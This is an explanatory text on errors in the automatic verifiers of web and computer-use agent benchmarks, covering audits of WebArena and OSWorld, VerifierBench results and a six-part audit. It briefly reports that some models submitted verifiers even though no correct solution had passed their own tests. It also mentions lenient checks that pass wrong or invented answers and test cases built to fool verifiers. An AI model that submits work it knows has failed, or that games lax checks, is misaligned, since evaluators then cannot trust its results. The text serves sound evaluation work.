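Users of a flawed benchmark can repair its verifiers instead of abandoning it. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks in WebArena, which run on self-hosted copies of shops, forums and other sites. It replaced simple text searches with comparisons that recognise different ways of writing the same value, and added database checks for tasks that change data. These repairs reduced false rejections by about 11% for one baseline agent.

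Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, show how much such errors can change scores. They ran GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset with the original verifiers, then had people review every failed run. The agent kept a written memory of its progress, and in two of the four set-ups it also had a guide to the steps.

| Set-up | Original score | Score after human review |
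|---|---|---|
| Memory, 15 steps | 29.7% | 35.2% |
| Memory and guide, 15 steps | 29.7% | 37.0% |
| Memory, 25 steps | 26.1% | 34.5% |
| Memory and guide, 25 steps | 30.9% | 38.2% |

Across the four set-ups, the verifiers passed 192 runs, and the reviewers found another 47 successes. The verifiers' sensitivity was therefore at most about 80%. Common causes of the missed successes were correct answers in an unexpected format and successful changes that the final check didn't detect.

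The errors also distorted comparisons between versions of the agent. With memory alone, the agent was originally scored as having six fewer successes when the limit was raised from 15 to 25 steps. The review reduced the difference to one, because the verifiers had missed 14 successes in the longer runs and nine in the shorter ones. Most of the apparent decline therefore came from verifier errors, even though the verifiers had not changed.

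The corrected scores may be too high because the reviewers looked only at failed runs, so they could only add successes. *Environment Maps* (2026) found that checks of the original type also passed some runs with wrong or invented answers, which fits the overstatement Zhu and colleagues measured.

### How a fixed verifier goes stale

A verifier's error rate can change even if nobody edits its code, because applications are updated, websites change, or agents start solving tasks in new ways. For example, an update to darktable moved its photo tags to a different database file.

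The developers of OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, spent over 400 hours checking it before its release in April 2024. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), users had reported about 300 problems by July 2025, and a team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them. One website had removed the export button that a task needed. Others had started blocking automated visitors, and some booking tasks had stopped working because their dates had passed.

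Agents had also found solutions that the developers hadn't considered. One task asked for a custom background in the code editor VS Code. The developers had marked it impossible because the editor has no such setting, but an agent could do it by installing an extension. This kind of staleness is easy to miss because the environment hasn't changed. If better agents try more methods, the same verifier may reject more valid work, and part of their improvement won't show up in the score.

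Verifier errors also matter more when few real failures remain. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed OSWorld when the best score was almost 70% and found serious errors in about 10% of tasks. Some checks were too strict. In one task, the user gave only the dates for a car rental, but the verifier also required pick-up and return at noon. Other checks were too lenient, such as one that accepted any reduction in a spreadsheet's zoom, however small the text became. By August 2026, the top score was 86.0%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. If the error rate is still about 10%, faulty tasks could explain much of the remaining gap to 100%.

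Hosting copies of websites prevents only some of these problems. *Web$hell* (2026) ran only 789 of WebArena Verified's 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 was no longer available to download.

Scores from before and after a repair aren't comparable. Epoch AI reports that the July 2025 update changed most of OSWorld's task instructions, and that its developers have since changed about 10% again. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from fixing tasks that were impossible. As with a new judge, the remedy is to grade old runs again. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation describes how to do this from recorded logs, without running the websites.

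### Can models write verifiers?

Repairing hundreds of verifiers by hand takes months, so teams may want models to write them. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 19 models write verifiers. Each model received the same instructions and environment as an agent solving the task, and had to write a program to pass or fail any proposed solution.

The benchmark has 222 tasks from six agent benchmarks. In 95 tasks the verifier checks tool calls, in 80 it checks the state of an environment or the agent's interactions with it, and in 47 it checks code. Yin and colleagues ran the finished verifiers on 4,993 hidden test cases:

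- 222 reference solutions, one for each task
- 1,344 valid variants, which differ in presentation or method
- 2,629 ordinary mistakes, such as incomplete solutions
- 798 deliberate attempts to fool the verifier

The main score, normalised balanced accuracy, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 100, with both in per cent. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by this same quantity. A verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. The table shows six of the 19 models, with small differences due to rounding.

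| Model | Valid solutions accepted (%) | Invalid solutions rejected (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4 | 94.6 | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2 | 83.2 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8 | 96.0 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4 | 83.3 | 35.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1 | 89.5 | 10.6 |

The software around the model also mattered. Opus 4.8 reached 66.2 in Claude Code, the best result, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 26.2 in Codex. Reasoning settings differed too, so the software may not be the only cause.

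All 19 models were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. The gap was widest for tasks that check state, where the verifiers accepted 27.7% of valid solutions on average, compared with 79.2% for tool calls.

This happens partly because a solution usually has to satisfy every condition in the verifier, so one condition that the task doesn't require can be enough to reject all the valid solutions. An invalid solution has to break only one condition to be rejected, and the rejection counts as correct even if that condition was unjustified. In one shopping task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of words to identify office products but left out "headphones", so the verifier counted two office products instead of three and rejected all nine valid solutions.

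Among nine models with detailed records, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every test case for their task. In a separate set of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers, about a third rejected every test case.

The models could test their verifiers on solutions they wrote themselves, but this often didn't reveal the problem. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers, mostly to find out why the self-tests hadn't exposed the faults. In eight cases, the model had tried only solutions that met the verifier's unjustified condition. For example, one verifier rejected changes to certain source files, and the model's own test solution never touched those files. In the other eight, no correct solution had passed, and the model submitted the verifier anyway. The team picked these cases because they had failed, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is.

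Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort didn't solve this. Its overall score changed by about one point or less, and it more often used up its 20 allowed test runs. A simpler remedy is to try one known correct solution on every verifier. This would expose all the verifiers that reject everything, which cause most false rejections.

### A six-part audit

Yin and colleagues also had to make sure that the original benchmarks' verifiers were good enough to serve as the reference. Their audit has six checks:

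1. **Replay:** run the verifier on every test case and compare its verdict with the expected one.
2. **Repeatability:** run it again from the same starting state and confirm that the verdict is the same.
3. **Provenance:** link every verdict to the exact test case and version of the verifier.
4. **Consistency:** make sure that cases which look identical to the verifier don't have opposite labels.
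5. **Trivial verifiers:** confirm that the test cases would expose a verifier that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution.
6. **Mutation testing:** remove or weaken one of the verifier's conditions and confirm that the verdict changes on at least one test case.

The last two checks test the test cases. If deleting a condition changes no verdicts, the cases can't show whether that condition works.

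The audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of those, the code that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. When a verifier and a label disagreed, the team checked the task's requirements to decide which was wrong.

But the audit can find a false rejection only if someone has written a valid solution that the verifier rejects. The 47 coding tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, where earlier reviewers missed many such solutions, so some of the reference verifiers may still be too strict.

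### Checking verifiers in every language and domain

None of these audits compares verifier errors between languages, although a difference would distort scores as an uneven judge does. To find such differences, a team can adapt the audit to each cell, using known-good, known-bad and alternative solutions. This table uses the French mileage task from the previous section, in which the agent has to email a treasurer the amount €42.56. It assumes that only the amount matters and that the verifier simply searches the email for "42,56".

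| Type of solution | Text in the email | Correct verdict | Verifier's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known good | 42,56 € | Pass | Pass |
| Alternative | 42.56 € | Pass | Fail |
| Alternative | quarante-deux euros et cinquante-six centimes | Pass | Fail |
| Known bad | 142,56 € | Fail | Pass |
| Known bad | Le montant n'est pas de 42,56 € ("The amount is not €42.56") | Fail | Pass |
| Known bad | No email | Fail | Fail |

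A team that tried only the first and last rows would think the verifier was perfect.

Native speakers should write the good and alternative solutions from the instructions, without seeing the verifier. Translated English solutions aren't enough, because they may keep English number formats, name spellings or sentence patterns that a native speaker would avoid. Two people working separately are more likely to produce different valid solutions. One bad solution can be the task left undone, and the others can be copies of a good solution with one requirement broken in each. Every condition in the verifier needs at least one bad solution that only that condition catches.

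The number of solutions limits what the team can conclude. If a verifier accepts valid solutions to 60 different tasks in a cell, its false-rejection rate there could still be about 5%, because a verifier with that rate would accept all 60 about one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). Covering 36 cells this way would take 2,160 solutions. Writing them takes a lot of work, but the team can rerun them with almost no effort whenever it changes a verifier, an application or a website.

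Prepared solutions are also easier to grade than real runs, as the MiniWeb verifiers showed. People should therefore review a random sample of both passed and failed runs in each cell, and repeat the review for each new agent. If they find a valid run that the verifier rejected, the team can repair the verifier and add the run to that language's collection of alternative solutions.
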